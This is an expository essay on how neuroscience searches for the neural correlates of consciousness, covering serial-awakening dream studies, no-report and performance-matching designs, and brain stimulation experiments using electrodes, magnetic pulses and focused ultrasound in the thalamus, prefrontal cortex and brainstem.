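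Dreams offer a better comparison. People woken from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, nearly always report a dream, while people woken from other stages sometimes report a dream and sometimes report nothing. An experimenter can therefore compare dreaming with dreamless sleep within one of those other stages. In both cases the sleeper's eyes are closed, the body is still and no drug is involved.

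Siclari and colleagues (2017) looked for this activity using serial awakenings. Their subjects slept in a laboratory wearing a dense net of electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. An alarm woke them many times a night, and each time they said what had been going through their mind just before it. Sometimes they described a dream, sometimes they were sure they had been dreaming but couldn't say about what, and sometimes they reported no experience. The researchers then compared the EEG from the moments before each alarm. In both REM and non-REM sleep, when subjects had been dreaming, there was less slow-wave activity in a region at the back of the cortex than when they reported no experience. The paper calls this region a posterior hot zone.

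Brain activity also reflected what people dreamed about. Fast activity increased near the fusiform face area when a dream contained a face, as it does when awake people see one. In a final experiment, the team monitored the hot zone in real time, woke seven people based on its activity, and predicted with about 87 per cent accuracy whether they would report a dream.

These results are among the best evidence for a correlate of the conscious state, but they depend on memory, because someone who reports no experience may have had a dream and forgotten it on waking. The middle group of subjects, who knew they had dreamed but had forgotten the dream, provides a limited check on this problem. Subjects who could describe their dreams had more fast activity in frontal and parietal areas than this group, which suggests that at least some frontal activity goes with remembering a dream rather than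 having one.

An independent attempt by Wong and colleagues (2020) was less successful. One team of researchers collected 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half of them from just before a dream report. A second team, which wasn't told which recordings those were, tried to identify them from the strength of slow and fast activity at different electrodes. It never did better than chance, even after learning more about the recordings. This is a reason to seek a larger replication before calling the hot zone the full NCC, but it is not a refutation, because the sample was small and the methods differed from Siclari's.

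### What comes before an experience and what comes after

Even if two conditions differ only in whether the subject sees the stimulus, subtracting one recording from the other does not isolate the neural correlate of consciousness. In *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, Aru and colleagues (2012) pointed out that three kinds of activity will differ between the conditions. Some activity makes the experience possible (the prerequisites of consciousness), some is the correlate itself, and some follows because the subject has had the experience (the consequences).

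Attention is a typical prerequisite. If a subject's attention wanders before a faint flash, the subject is more likely to miss it, so activity related to attention will differ between seen and unseen trials even though it started before the flash. An example of a consequence is activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is essential for forming memories. In patients with electrodes there for medical reasons, some of these neurons fire strongly when the patient recognises a briefly flashed picture and hardly at all when the patient misses it. Despite this close correlation, people who have lost this region on both sides of the brain can still see pictures perfectly well, but they can't remember them later.

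Timing alone does not distinguish the three kinds, since a prerequisite can continue during the experience and a consequence can begin almost at once. Researchers can also produce the same experience in more than one way. Aru and another group of colleagues (2012) showed degraded pictures to epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their visual cortex. The patients recognised more pictures when the pictures were clearer, and also when they had seen clear versions beforehand. A true correlate of the experience should increase in both cases. Fast, rhythmic activity known as gamma-band activity increased only when the pictures were clearer, which suggests that it depended on the quality of the input.

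Pitts and colleagues (2014) asked whether gamma activity might be a consequence of experience. They noted that in most earlier studies the stimulus mattered to the subject's task, so people who saw it then had to do something with it. Their experiment used inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In the first phase, shapes appeared in the background while subjects worked on a different task. In the second, subjects knew about the shapes but were still busy with the original task. In the third, the shapes became the task. Gamma activity and a late brain wave called the P3 appeared when the shapes were relevant to the task, and seeing the shapes was not enough to produce either. Gamma activity includes Crick's rhythm of forty cycles a second, so this result and Aru's both count against his old suggestion.

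### Taking away the report

The easiest consequence to remove is the report. A person who presses a button to say "face" has to decide that it was a face, keep the decision in mind and move a finger. All of these steps involve frontal areas, where many contrasts had found activity. In a no-report paradigm, the researcher relies on involuntary signs instead.

Frässle and colleagues (2014) used two such signs for binocular rivalry. They showed each eye a striped pattern, with the two patterns drifting in opposite directions. A person's eyes automatically follow the pattern they are seeing and then jump back, so the direction of this movement shows which pattern that is. When the patterns also differed in brightness, the pupils widened or narrowed with each switch. When subjects also pressed buttons to report what they saw, their reports matched the eye signs. In this condition, brain scans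 showed more activity in occipital, parietal and frontal areas during switches than during a playback of similar changes on the screen. When the subjects just watched, the extra occipital and parietal activity remained, but the extra frontal activity was no longer detectable. The team concluded that the frontal activity had more to do with introspection and reporting than with rivalry.

Much of the argument over EEG has been about the P3b, a late form of the P3 wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is large when subjects report seeing something and nearly absent when they don't, and supporters of global neuronal workspace theory had long treated it as a signature of consciousness. According to this theory, content becomes conscious when a brain-wide network centred on prefrontal cortex broadcasts it. Cohen, Pitts and colleagues (2020) showed subjects pictures of animals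 and objects, and made the pictures visible or invisible by changing how close in time masks came to them. Subjects reported what they saw in only half the trials. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when subjects had to report them and none when they didn't, although the pictures themselves had not changed.

Other waves still accompany awareness when people don't report what they see. In many experiments, seen stimuli produce a more negative voltage over the back of the head than unseen ones, starting between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, even when the stimuli are irrelevant to the task. Cohen and colleagues (2024) later varied the strength of the stimulus in steps and found a wave at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, over the front and middle of the head, that went with awareness whether or not people reported anything. Earlier signals rose in proportion to the strength of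 the stimulus, while later ones, including the P3b, again appeared only with a report. A wave's position on the scalp is a poor guide to where in the brain it comes from, so this finding alone does not favour the front of the brain over the back.

Experiments without reports have not ruled out the prefrontal cortex. Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues (2022) repeated the masking experiment in a scanner. Overall frontal activity for visible pictures disappeared when participants made no report, as expected from Frässle's results. But a computer analysis of the fine pattern of frontal activity could still tell visible pictures from invisible ones. In monkeys, too, researchers can tell from recordings of prefrontal neurons during rivalry what the animal is seeing, even when it makes no report. A scan that averages over millions of neurons can miss such differences because some cells become more active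 while others become less active.

Dehaene (2026) has adjusted the workspace account to fit these findings. His lecture slides from February describe the broadcast as a sudden burst of activity, lasting at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, that synchronizes distant parts of the brain. The burst should occur whenever someone consciously perceives something, but should last longer if the person needs to do something with the information. A missing P3b would then mean only that the burst was short. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though it abandons the P3b as a marker of consciousness after the theory's supporters had relied on it for years. The account remains testable as long as they specify what a short burst would look like in an EEG and accept its absence as a failure of the theory.

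### Thinking without reporting

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block objects that no-report experiments remove too little, because subjects who say nothing may still be thinking about what they see. A person lying in a scanner while a pattern keeps switching direction might easily notice the switches, count them or wonder when the next one will come. Any of these thoughts could produce frontal activity that closely follows the experience without being part of it. Block calls for a no-cognition paradigm, in which the experience changes but gives the subject nothing to think about.

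His example builds on a rivalry experiment by Brascamp and colleagues (2015). They showed the two eyes images so alike that people could not tell when one replaced the other. Switches between the images came with almost no detectable activity in the frontal and parietal areas that usually respond to them. If the subjects' experience was still changing, this is strong evidence that those areas respond to noticing the switch. Someone who ties experience to access will reply that a change nobody can notice is not a change in experience, and that Brascamp found only a switch in visual processing. This is the same reply as the one to Sperling's unreported letters, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

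A more practical response is to keep people busy, as Pitts did, so that they have little chance to think about the stimulus. But busy people also attend to it less, and may experience it less clearly or not at all. The involuntary signs pose a different problem. They are partly reflexes, and a reflex might respond to a stimulus the person does not see, in which case a researcher who relied on the sign would count unconscious processing as part of the correlate. A no-report result is therefore most convincing when researchers compare it with a report result from the same people and look for what the two have in common. Block's objection mostly concerns activity that remains when people don't report. It does not restore the case for the P3b, which disappeared even though the subjects were free to think about the pictures.

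### When the unseen stimulus is also a weaker one

All of these refinements deal with what happens after an experience. The threshold calculation above revealed a different problem, which a no-report design doesn't solve. When people fail to see a stimulus, their brains have usually processed it badly. Subjects do little better than chance when asked whether an unseen shape was a square or a diamond, but they are almost always right about clearly visible shapes. Differences in brain activity between seen and unseen shapes may therefore reflect how much information the brain has about the shape.

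Performance matching is meant to deal with this by comparing two conditions in which subjects answer equally well but differ in how often they say they saw the stimulus. Lau and Passingham (2006) found such a pair using metacontrast masking, in which the mask surrounds the target without overlapping it. As the delay between target and mask grows, accuracy falls and then rises, so a short delay and a longer one can produce the same accuracy. They chose delays of roughly 30 and 100 milliseconds. Subjects said "seen" less often at the shorter delay, though still on many trials, which is why Lau and Passingham call this "relative blindsight". Brain scans showed greater activity in one part of the left prefrontal cortex at the longer delay.

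If accuracy is a fair measure of how well the brain processes a stimulus, that prefrontal activity reflects something more than processing. Jannati and Di Lollo's objection, that the shape and mask fuse at the shorter delay, is a reason to doubt that accuracy is a fair measure, since two quite different images could lead to equally accurate answers. The design also has a confound that no-report studies remove. Subjects had to judge on every trial whether they had seen the shape, and the prefrontal activity might come from that judgement. Fixing both problems at once would be hard, because researchers can only match performance by asking for answers. They could match performance in one session and record brain activity without reports in another, but they would have to assume that performance was still matched in the second session.

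Lau and his co-authors think the weakness is general. In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*, published in Neuron in 2026, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Lau and Joseph LeDoux argue that masking, rivalry and threshold detection all change how well the brain can process information as well as changing experience. Findings that researchers cite in support of a theory of consciousness may therefore reflect general processing, and may be of limited use in choosing between theories. Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* includes the paper's abstract and summarizes the argument. In *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, the science writer Horgan (2026) described the paper as an attack on sloppy definitions. Its criticism of the experiments is more damaging, because a better definition would not separate processing from experience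 when the two always change together in the data.

The criticism clearly applies to masking and threshold detection. It also applies to rivalry, because people are worse at noticing changes in the picture they are not currently seeing. A similar problem may affect the dream studies, which the paper does not list. A patch of cortex with fewer slow waves can probably process more information of every kind, and that extra processing might contribute to the experience or merely accompany it.

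The paper recommends studying blindsight and hemispatial neglect, the condition of the patients in Hohwy's example of the face area. Patients with these conditions can perceive and respond to things without being aware of them. Blindsight is an unreliable basis for this research, though, if Phillips is right that the patients see dimly and are reluctant to say so. The matched comparison of the two sides of GY's visual field is the most useful model, but it concerns one man whose brain had had decades to reorganise.

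The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already objected to the underlying assumption that signal strength is a confound in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), a reply to similar claims by Michel and Lau, although he admires much of Michel's criticism of the field. A confound has to be something other than the thing under study. If strong signals in the visual system are part of what makes a stimulus conscious, an experimenter who equalises them has removed part of the correlate and will find only what remains. Whether signal strength is a confound or part of the correlate depends on the theory one accepts. Matching performance is still useful because it separates theories that make signal strength central from theories that require something further, but differences in brain activity that disappear after matching may still be part of the correlate.

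### If waking experience has gaps

Every contrast described so far assumes that a healthy, waking person looking at a visible picture is experiencing it. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts question a common belief behind this assumption, that waking life is a continuous stream of consciousness. They blame this belief for the field's current impasse and suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with uneven rhythms and notes off the beat. The proposal is striking coming from Pitts, whose own experiments did much to discredit the P3b.

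Some evidence for gaps comes from research on mind blanking, when awake people report that nothing was going through their mind. Estimates put it at 5 to 20 per cent of waking life. Nautilus' *Here's What Happens to Your Brain When Your Mind Goes Blank* (2026) describes an EEG study of 62 volunteers who worked on a tedious task for an hour and forty minutes. The researchers interrupted them at random and asked whether they had been thinking about the task, something else or nothing. Before reports of nothing, distant parts of the cortex exchanged less information, and signals representing sights and sounds were weaker. The volunteers might have had no experience at those moments, or they might have had one that they did not attend to, remember or find words for. Andrillon (2025), in *Where is my mind*, includes such lapses among the possible explanations but argues that mind blanking challenges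 the idea of a constant stream.

Gaps might also be too short for anyone to notice. *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* discusses the idea that perception comes in separate frames. Two flashes a fixed interval apart would then look simultaneous if they fell within one frame and successive if they fell in different frames. The alternation at 15 times a second in the rivalry preprint would fit this idea, but cycles in brain activity do not establish that experience also comes in cycles.

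Gaps in experience would matter most for the no-report experiments. Cohen and Pitts counted the visible pictures in the no-report trials as experienced, because people saw the same pictures when they had to report them. But if experience is intermittent, people with no reason to care about the pictures may have experienced only a few of them. The missing P3b could then reflect missing experience, and the remaining early waves would reflect unconscious processing of pictures that people could have seen but didn't. Results that had counted against workspace theory would then be compatible with it. Reanalyzing the recordings would not settle the matter, since asking people whether they experienced a picture gives them a reason to attend to it, which may itself cause the experience. Random interruptions, as in the mind-blanking study, would help, because the question comes after the moment it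 concerns. They would have to come very soon after the picture, or forgetting it would look the same as never having experienced it.

### One correlate or many

Three decades of such experiments have produced many candidate correlates, but *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, a review of the field by Lepauvre and Melloni, found no account that everyone accepts. The confounds might explain this. If each method brings in its own prerequisites and consequences, different methods will pick out different areas even if there is only one correlate.

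In *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Biyu He offers a different explanation, that there may be no single correlate to find. Even within conscious vision, she argues, the brain regions involved, the time at which their activity begins and the direction in which information flows between them all vary with external factors and the state of the person's brain. For example, recognising a blurred picture from memory might rely on signals travelling back from higher areas to the visual cortex, while seeing a bright flash does not. A search for an NCC common to all experiences may therefore be fruitless, and she proposes a pluralistic framework instead.

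Her evidence is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to identify consciousness with one region or one brain wave. It is less of a problem for a theory in which the common factor is more abstract, such as a pattern of activity that can arise in several places and at several speeds. Some of the variation she describes may also belong to the prerequisites, since a blurred picture and a bright flash could lead to the same final event by different routes. Researchers could test this by producing the same experience in several ways, as Aru did with clear and familiar pictures, while controlling for report and performance. If the activity still differed each time, He's case would be much stronger. Searle's second step would then require a separate test for each correlate, and switching off one would reveal little about the others.

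## Testing whether a correlate is a cause

A brain event can accompany an experience in every careful comparison without helping to produce it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to carry out Searle's two tests, removing the event to see whether it is necessary and producing it artificially to see whether it is sufficient. Semmelweis could have doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime and then count deaths. Researchers have fewer opportunities to intervene in a living human brain, and the results are harder to interpret.

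### How the tests mislead

The removal test can miss a real cause that has a backup. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patients with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex, where the other side can often compensate. Someone who studied only these patients might conclude that the prefrontal cortex plays no role in experience. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a background condition, such as the blood supply, as the cause.

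Producing a candidate artificially carries a different risk, because stimulation spreads. Freeman and his co-authors illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. Suppose that feeling pain consists in activity at one of two junctions between neurons, or at both together. One junction is in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the brain's midline, and the other is in the periaqueductal grey, deep in the brainstem. The two regions send signals to each other. An experimenter who excites the cingulate and gets a report of pain has probably excited the brainstem junction as well, so all three possibilities remain open. Suppressing the cingulate doesn't help much, since the brainstem then loses some of its input. To tell the possibilities apart, the experimenter would have to excite one region while silencing the other, or block the signals between them.

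In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of human primary visual cortex* (2016), Lee, Kim and colleagues aimed ultrasound at the first visual area of the cortex, and volunteers reported seeing light. A scanner running at the same time showed activity in that area and in a network of other regions involved in vision and higher-order thinking, so what the volunteers saw might have depended on any of them.

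An intervention can also change what people report without changing their experience, for example by making them sleepier, more forgetful or stricter about when they say they perceived something. Researchers still have to separate sensitivity (how well people can detect a stimulus) from criterion (how much evidence they need before they report it). With an anaesthetised monkey, they have no report to analyse.

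### What researchers can interfere with

Brain damage from strokes, injuries and surgery provides the oldest evidence. The damage can be anywhere in the brain, but it rarely follows the boundaries relevant to a theory. The brain has also often reorganised by the time researchers test the patient.

Stimulating the brain directly with electrodes is more precise. Scientific American dates the first such stimulation of a conscious patient to 1874, when the American physician Robert Bartholow caused his patient pain and probably hastened her death. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made the method a routine way to map the cortex before operations. Patients can stay awake and describe what each pulse of current does. But surgeons put electrodes where the patient's illness requires them, and only people who need an operation take part.

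Researchers can use transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) on healthy people. A coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which make currents flow in the cortex underneath. Pulses over the visual cortex can stop people from seeing a stimulus or make them see flashes called phosphenes. Researchers can't target deep structures with TMS, and it affects too large a patch of cortex for fine mapping.

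Focused ultrasound reaches deeper into the brain. A transducer on the scalp sends pressure waves through the skull to converge on one spot, where the vibration changes how neurons fire. The smallest possible spot is about one wavelength across. Sound travels through tissue at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so at 500,000 cycles a second the wavelength is about 3 millimetres. A higher frequency would make the spot smaller, but the skull would absorb more of the sound. A centimetre of bone lets through about a tenth of the intensity at 500,000 cycles a second, and about a hundredth at a million. Most researchers therefore accept the larger spot. In practice it is often wider than 3 millimetres, because the skull bends the beam and some transducers stretch the focus to tens of millimetres.

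| Tool | Depth | Precision | Risks and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | Any | Depends on the injury | Permanent, and the brain may compensate |
| Implanted electrodes | Any | High at the electrode, but the effects spread | Surgery, so patients only |
| Magnetic stimulation | Cortex only | Coarse | No surgery, but some pulse patterns raise safety concerns |
| Drugs | Whole brain, unless injected locally | Low | Side effects throughout the body |
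| Focused ultrasound | Cortex and deep structures | A few millimetres at best | Safe at low intensity so far, but uncertain in its effects |

Ultrasound pulses may excite neurons or suppress them, depending on their timing and strength, and studies disagree too much for anyone to predict which. Volunteers may also hear the device, so a brain response could be a response to the sound. Freeman's group cites a more recent experiment in which stimulating the visual cortex produced no flashes. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of cortical and thalamic somatosensory areas in human* (2023), Kim, Lee and colleagues stimulated the brain's touch pathway and recorded an electrical response in every volunteer, but only some of them felt anything in the hand. If those who reported nothing really felt nothing, a measurable response in the touch pathway is not sufficient for a feeling of touch.

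### Waking an anaesthetised monkey

Some experiments stimulate the central thalamus, a group of small nuclei that link the brainstem's arousal systems with much of the cortex. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and her colleagues kept macaques under steady anaesthesia and stimulated one of these nuclei, the central lateral nucleus, with 50 pulses of current a second. The animals began to rouse while still receiving the anaesthetic. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* reproduces a map of 90 stimulation sites in one animal, marked by how much the animal roused when each was stimulated.

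The main strength of the design is the steady dose, as in Scheinin's scanning study. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* about the drug's many unspecific effects. Because the dose was steady, a change in those effects is unlikely to explain why the animals roused.

In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, Tasserie and colleagues stimulated the thalamus of two anaesthetised macaques and scored their arousal on a clinical scale. Both animals scored 11 when awake and 0 under anaesthesia. Weak stimulation of the central thalamus raised the score to 3. Strong stimulation raised it to 9, and the monkeys opened their eyes, moved their limbs and breathed spontaneously. As a control, the team also stimulated the nearby ventral lateral thalamus. The score stayed at 0 at either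 strength, so stimulating just any part of the thalamus is not enough to restore arousal.

In a third experiment, Bastos and colleagues used a much faster rhythm, 180 pulses a second. They scored each monkey's wakefulness from 0 to 6, based on whether it opened its eyes, moved its limbs more and blinked when a puff of air hit its face. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* reports that the monkeys roused, but the electrical signs of unconsciousness in their brains only partly reversed.

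The scores measure wakeful behaviour. An animal that opens its eyes and blinks at a puff of air is probably having experiences again, but some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes and show no sign of awareness. Tasserie's team also used a listening task, treating the brain's response to sounds as an indication of awareness. However, *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that the team collected no such data while stimulating the control site. There is therefore good evidence that the location of stimulation matters for arousal, but none that it matters for awareness. Strong stimulation also raised heart rate and blood pressure, so it was waking up the whole body along with whatever produces experience.

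Stimulating the same nucleus can also have the opposite effect. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus at certain frequencies caused lapses resembling absence seizures, the brief blank spells that some people with epilepsy have. In other experiments, researchers stimulated the nucleus with light. Fast stimulation aroused the animals, and slow stimulation made them stop what they were doing. An ordinary alarm signal would only wake an animal, so producing both effects is better evidence than waking alone that the nucleus regulates the conscious state.

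The experiments are consistent with two roles for the central thalamus. It may produce experience together with the cortex, or it may only put the cortex into a condition in which the cortex can produce experience, much as a light switch turns a light on and off without producing the light. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the thalamus also affects what an awake subject is conscious of.

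Fang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) looked for such an effect in patients who already had electrodes in the thalamus. The patients tried to detect faint stimuli while the team recorded from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time. Activity differed between seen and unseen trials earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar nuclei (which include the central lateral nucleus) and the medial nuclei than in the prefrontal cortex. In a commentary, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call these nuclei the "gatekeepers" of conscious perception and the study groundbreaking. Four of the commentary's seven authors also co-wrote the study.

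The word "gatekeeper" is stronger than the data support. Fang's team recorded brain activity but did not intervene, so their result belongs to Searle's first step. Activity that comes early and differs between seen and unseen trials could be a prerequisite for seeing, such as a moment of better attention. Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) have begun to intervene. In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, they passed current through electrodes in or near the mediodorsal nucleus, one of the medial nuclei, to see how it changed patients' experience and which parts of the brain responded.

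### The silent prefrontal cortex

The same method has produced some of the strongest evidence against a role for the prefrontal cortex in visual experience. If visual content becomes conscious in that region, passing current through it while a patient looks at something should change what the patient sees. Raccah, Block and Fox reviewed the surgical records in 2021 and found that stimulating the sides and front of the prefrontal cortex rarely produced any change that patients could report. Workspace theory and related theories usually rely on these parts. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the anterior cingulate cortex did produce emotions, smells, stray thoughts and occasional hallucinations, but these had little to do with what was in front of the patient.

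The pattern extends beyond the prefrontal cortex. *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* describes a Stanford project that mapped every effect one neurologist had observed during stimulation, and every site where he or she had observed none. Stimulation was least likely to change experience or behaviour at sites in the networks for abstract thought and the control of attention.

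Defenders of the prefrontal cortex reply that they would expect stimulating it to produce no experience, even if its distributed network as a whole is necessary for seeing. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so a current that excites thousands of them produces something like a natural signal, and the patient sees a flash. Prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of features, and neighbours may have little in common. Exciting a group of them, they argue, produces a pattern that the rest of the brain cannot use and that may have no effect.

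That is a good reply to the sufficiency test, since nobody would expect pressing forty keys on a keyboard at once to produce a sensible sentence. It is a weaker reply to the necessity test, because pressing forty keys does spoil a sentence that someone else is typing. Stimulation should at least disturb what the patient sees. A defender of the hypothesis then has to add that the network is so redundant that disturbing one spot does no harm. This may be true, since surgeons stimulate a small area on one side of the brain while the other side is still working. But a hypothesis that predicts no effect from either stimulation or local damage needs some other test that it could fail.

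There is evidence that the prefrontal cortex is involved. In 2010 Rounis and colleagues used rapid magnetic pulses to try to dampen activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Subjects saw a square and a diamond side by side, judged which was on the left, and rated how visible the shapes were. With accuracy matched, subjects gave lower visibility ratings after the pulses and became worse at telling their correct answers from their mistakes. Freeman and his co-authors consider this perhaps the most promising attempt to produce something like blindsight in healthy people, though they acknowledge concerns about the procedure's safety and whether others can replicate the result. As with Lau and Passingham's scans, the effect might lie in how subjects judged visibility rather than in how the shapes looked to them.

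Anaesthesia doesn't settle the matter either. Mass General's *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans* summarises a study that applied brief electrical pulses to people's brains when they were awake, in non-REM sleep and under general anaesthesia. Responses became fewer, smaller and less complex in both unconscious states. Under anaesthesia the prefrontal cortex was the most disrupted region, but in sleep the changes were much the same everywhere. If losing consciousness depended specifically on disrupting the prefrontal cortex, that region should have stood out in sleep too.

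### A plan for ultrasound

The engineer Freeman and his co-authors, including the philosopher Matthias Michel, propose using ultrasound to break this deadlock. They divide theories into cognitivist and non-cognitivist ones. Cognitivist theories hold that perception becomes conscious when it is available to thought, or when the brain monitors it, and most of them give the prefrontal cortex an essential role. Non-cognitivist theories hold that experience arises within the perceptual systems themselves, in the back of the cortex or in regions beneath the cortex, and that thinking about it is something extra.

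The central experiment suppresses the prefrontal cortex on both sides at once, so a negative result can't be explained in the usual way, by one side compensating for the other. If a cognitivist theory is right, subjects should still process the stimulus but lose some of their experience of it, as blindsight patients seem to. If a non-cognitivist theory is right, they might get worse at judging or reporting what they see, but they should still see it.

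To detect the difference, the researchers would use a test from work on GY. Signal detection theory predicts that people's sensitivity when choosing which of two intervals contained a stimulus, calculated in the usual way, will be √2 (about 1.41) times their sensitivity when saying "yes" or "no" to a single interval. The subject in the earlier worked example, with a yes/no sensitivity of 1.68, should therefore score 2.38 in forced choice. GY's yes/no sensitivity for stationary stimuli was lower than his forced-choice sensitivity predicted. Suppose ultrasound left the subject's forced-choice score at 2.38 but lowered the yes/no score to 1.2. The ratio would rise to about 2, which a stricter criterion alone cannot explain.

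However, a drifting criterion could explain this result, as Phillips thinks it does in GY. Suppressing the prefrontal cortex might make the volunteers' criteria drift even if everything still looked the same to them. The roadmap also calls for ratings of visibility, awareness and confidence, and for checking how well confidence tracks accuracy. If all of these fell together, that would be suggestive, but each is still a judgement that the prefrontal cortex may help to make.

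A negative result would be easier to interpret. If ultrasound suppressed the relevant areas on both sides of the brain and none of the measures changed, that would be strong evidence against cognitivist theories that depend on those areas. Researchers would have to confirm the suppression with a brain scan to rule out the possibility that the ultrasound had failed.

The plan includes a similar test for the back of the cortex. Some researchers, including those who ran the dream studies, place experience in a posterior hot zone, while others think this zone only supplies regions further along. Suppressing the hot zone should disturb perception on either view, so to tell the views apart, researchers would compare this with the effect of suppressing the regions it sends signals to, such as the frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus. A more ambitious version would use two ultrasound beams. One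 would stimulate the visual cortex to evoke a flash, and the other would silence a second region at varying delays. If the person still saw the flash while the second region was silent, that region would not be necessary for it. This would address the problem of spreading stimulation in the pain example, but ultrasound cannot yet produce flashes reliably enough for the test.

Another difficulty is that the effect of ultrasound may wear off before subjects finish the tests, which take hundreds or thousands of trials. Repeating the ultrasound at the start of each block can help. MIT News' *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works* reports that Freeman and Michel plan to begin with the visual cortex and then move on to the frontal areas. Michel said they do not know how well the tool will work.

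### Ultrasound in the human thalamus

Researchers have made more progress with ultrasound in the thalamus. In a 2024 preprint, Jang, Huang, Hudetz and their colleagues at the University of Michigan aimed ultrasound at four parts of the thalamus while volunteers performed a visual task. They compared two duty cycles, the proportion of each pulse cycle during which the sound is on. According to *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human*, a systematic review, a 70 per cent duty cycle made people more sensitive to the stimuli when the ultrasound was aimed at the ventral anterior thalamus. At 5 per cent, sensitivity did not increase, but stimulating any of the four parts shifted people's decision bias towards what Freeman's group describes as a more conservative criterion.

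Higher sensitivity means that more information about the picture got through, which may or may not have made it more vivid. A stricter criterion might not involve any change in experience. According to the review, the improvement also had a drawback, because 70 per cent stimulation made people less accurate at categorising what they saw, wherever the beam was aimed.

Hopkins, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, carried out a more complete comparison. Twenty-seven people each received three treatments on separate days: ultrasound to the left central thalamus, ultrasound to the left pulvinar (a nearby part of the thalamus involved in visual attention), and a sham. The pulses had a 5 per cent duty cycle and a pattern that earlier work suggested was suppressive. Before and after each treatment, the volunteers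 did two ten-minute tasks. In one they pressed a button whenever a counter appeared, and in the other they looked for a target after a cue showed where it would probably be.

After ultrasound to the central thalamus, volunteers responded to the counter about 9 milliseconds more slowly than after the sham treatment, and their odds of a lapse in attention were 1.64 times as high. They also missed more targets on both sides of the screen. Ultrasound to the pulvinar had no such effect on the counter task. The effects lasted through both tasks, or at least twenty minutes.

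This is the clearest evidence so far that altering the central thalamus changes arousal in healthy people, and the pulvinar is a good control because it is so close. But nobody lost consciousness, and the volunteers behaved like people who had slept badly. As a test of what causes experience, the study has the same limitation as the monkey experiments, and its effect was much smaller.

The pulvinar results bear more directly on conscious content. Volunteers detected fewer correctly cued targets on the right, the side opposite the stimulated pulvinar. They also pressed the button by mistake less often when a cue appeared on that side but no target followed. Hopkins and colleagues interpret this as a loss of attention to the right. But a stricter criterion for reporting a target would also reduce both hits and false alarms, and the Michigan group found such a shift with the same duty cycle.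 Freeman's group had predicted that disturbing the pulvinar would alter confidence and leave sensitivity unchanged. There are too few data to decide, since each session block had only about eleven trials with a cue on the right and no target, and several of the comparisons were not significant after correction for multiple testing. A longer version of the task with confidence ratings could distinguish between the explanations.

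Ultrasound to the central thalamus made healthy volunteers drowsier, but patients appear to respond in the opposite way. *Ultrasonic Deep Brain Neuromodulation in Acute Disorders of Consciousness* reports that eleven people with recent severe brain injuries became more responsive in the week after ultrasound to the same target. A damaged brain may react differently, or the pulses may not have had the same effect. The patients may also have been recovering anyway. *Therapies to Restore Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* raised that possibility about the first patient treated this way, only 19 days after the injury. Comparing patients with their own earlier condition cannot rule out such a recovery.

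### Pain and the brainstem

When surgeons stimulate the visual cortex, patients see light. Stimulating the hearing and touch areas produces sounds and tingling, but almost nothing surgeons do to the cortex causes pain. Devor (2007), in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, used this to argue that the cortex does not produce pain. Painful stimuli activate several cortical areas, but neither stimulating those areas nor epileptic discharges spreading through them causes pain, and damage to them does not abolish it.

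In a 2026 paper in *The Neuroscientist*, Marshall Devor and the neurologist Mark Baron extended the argument to consciousness in general. They propose that the cortex works out what is happening and how much it matters, and that a circuit in the brainstem determines which of this information a person feels. ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026) describes their work as a hypothesis paper that brings together existing findings and does not claim a proven mechanism.

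Ralls's *Where does consciousness begin?* gives the main figures. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain, is the recognised exception to the rule about pain, but in one study that Devor and Baron cite, stimulating it caused pain at only 8 of 313 sites. The most striking evidence comes from their own work, in which the team injected minute amounts of anaesthetic into the brains of 182 rats, 828 times in all. Judging by their behaviour, the rats lost consciousness only when the drug reached one small area of the brainstem, the mesopontine tegmentum. Ten billionths of a litre was enough to work there within seconds, while injections slightly off target had no effect.

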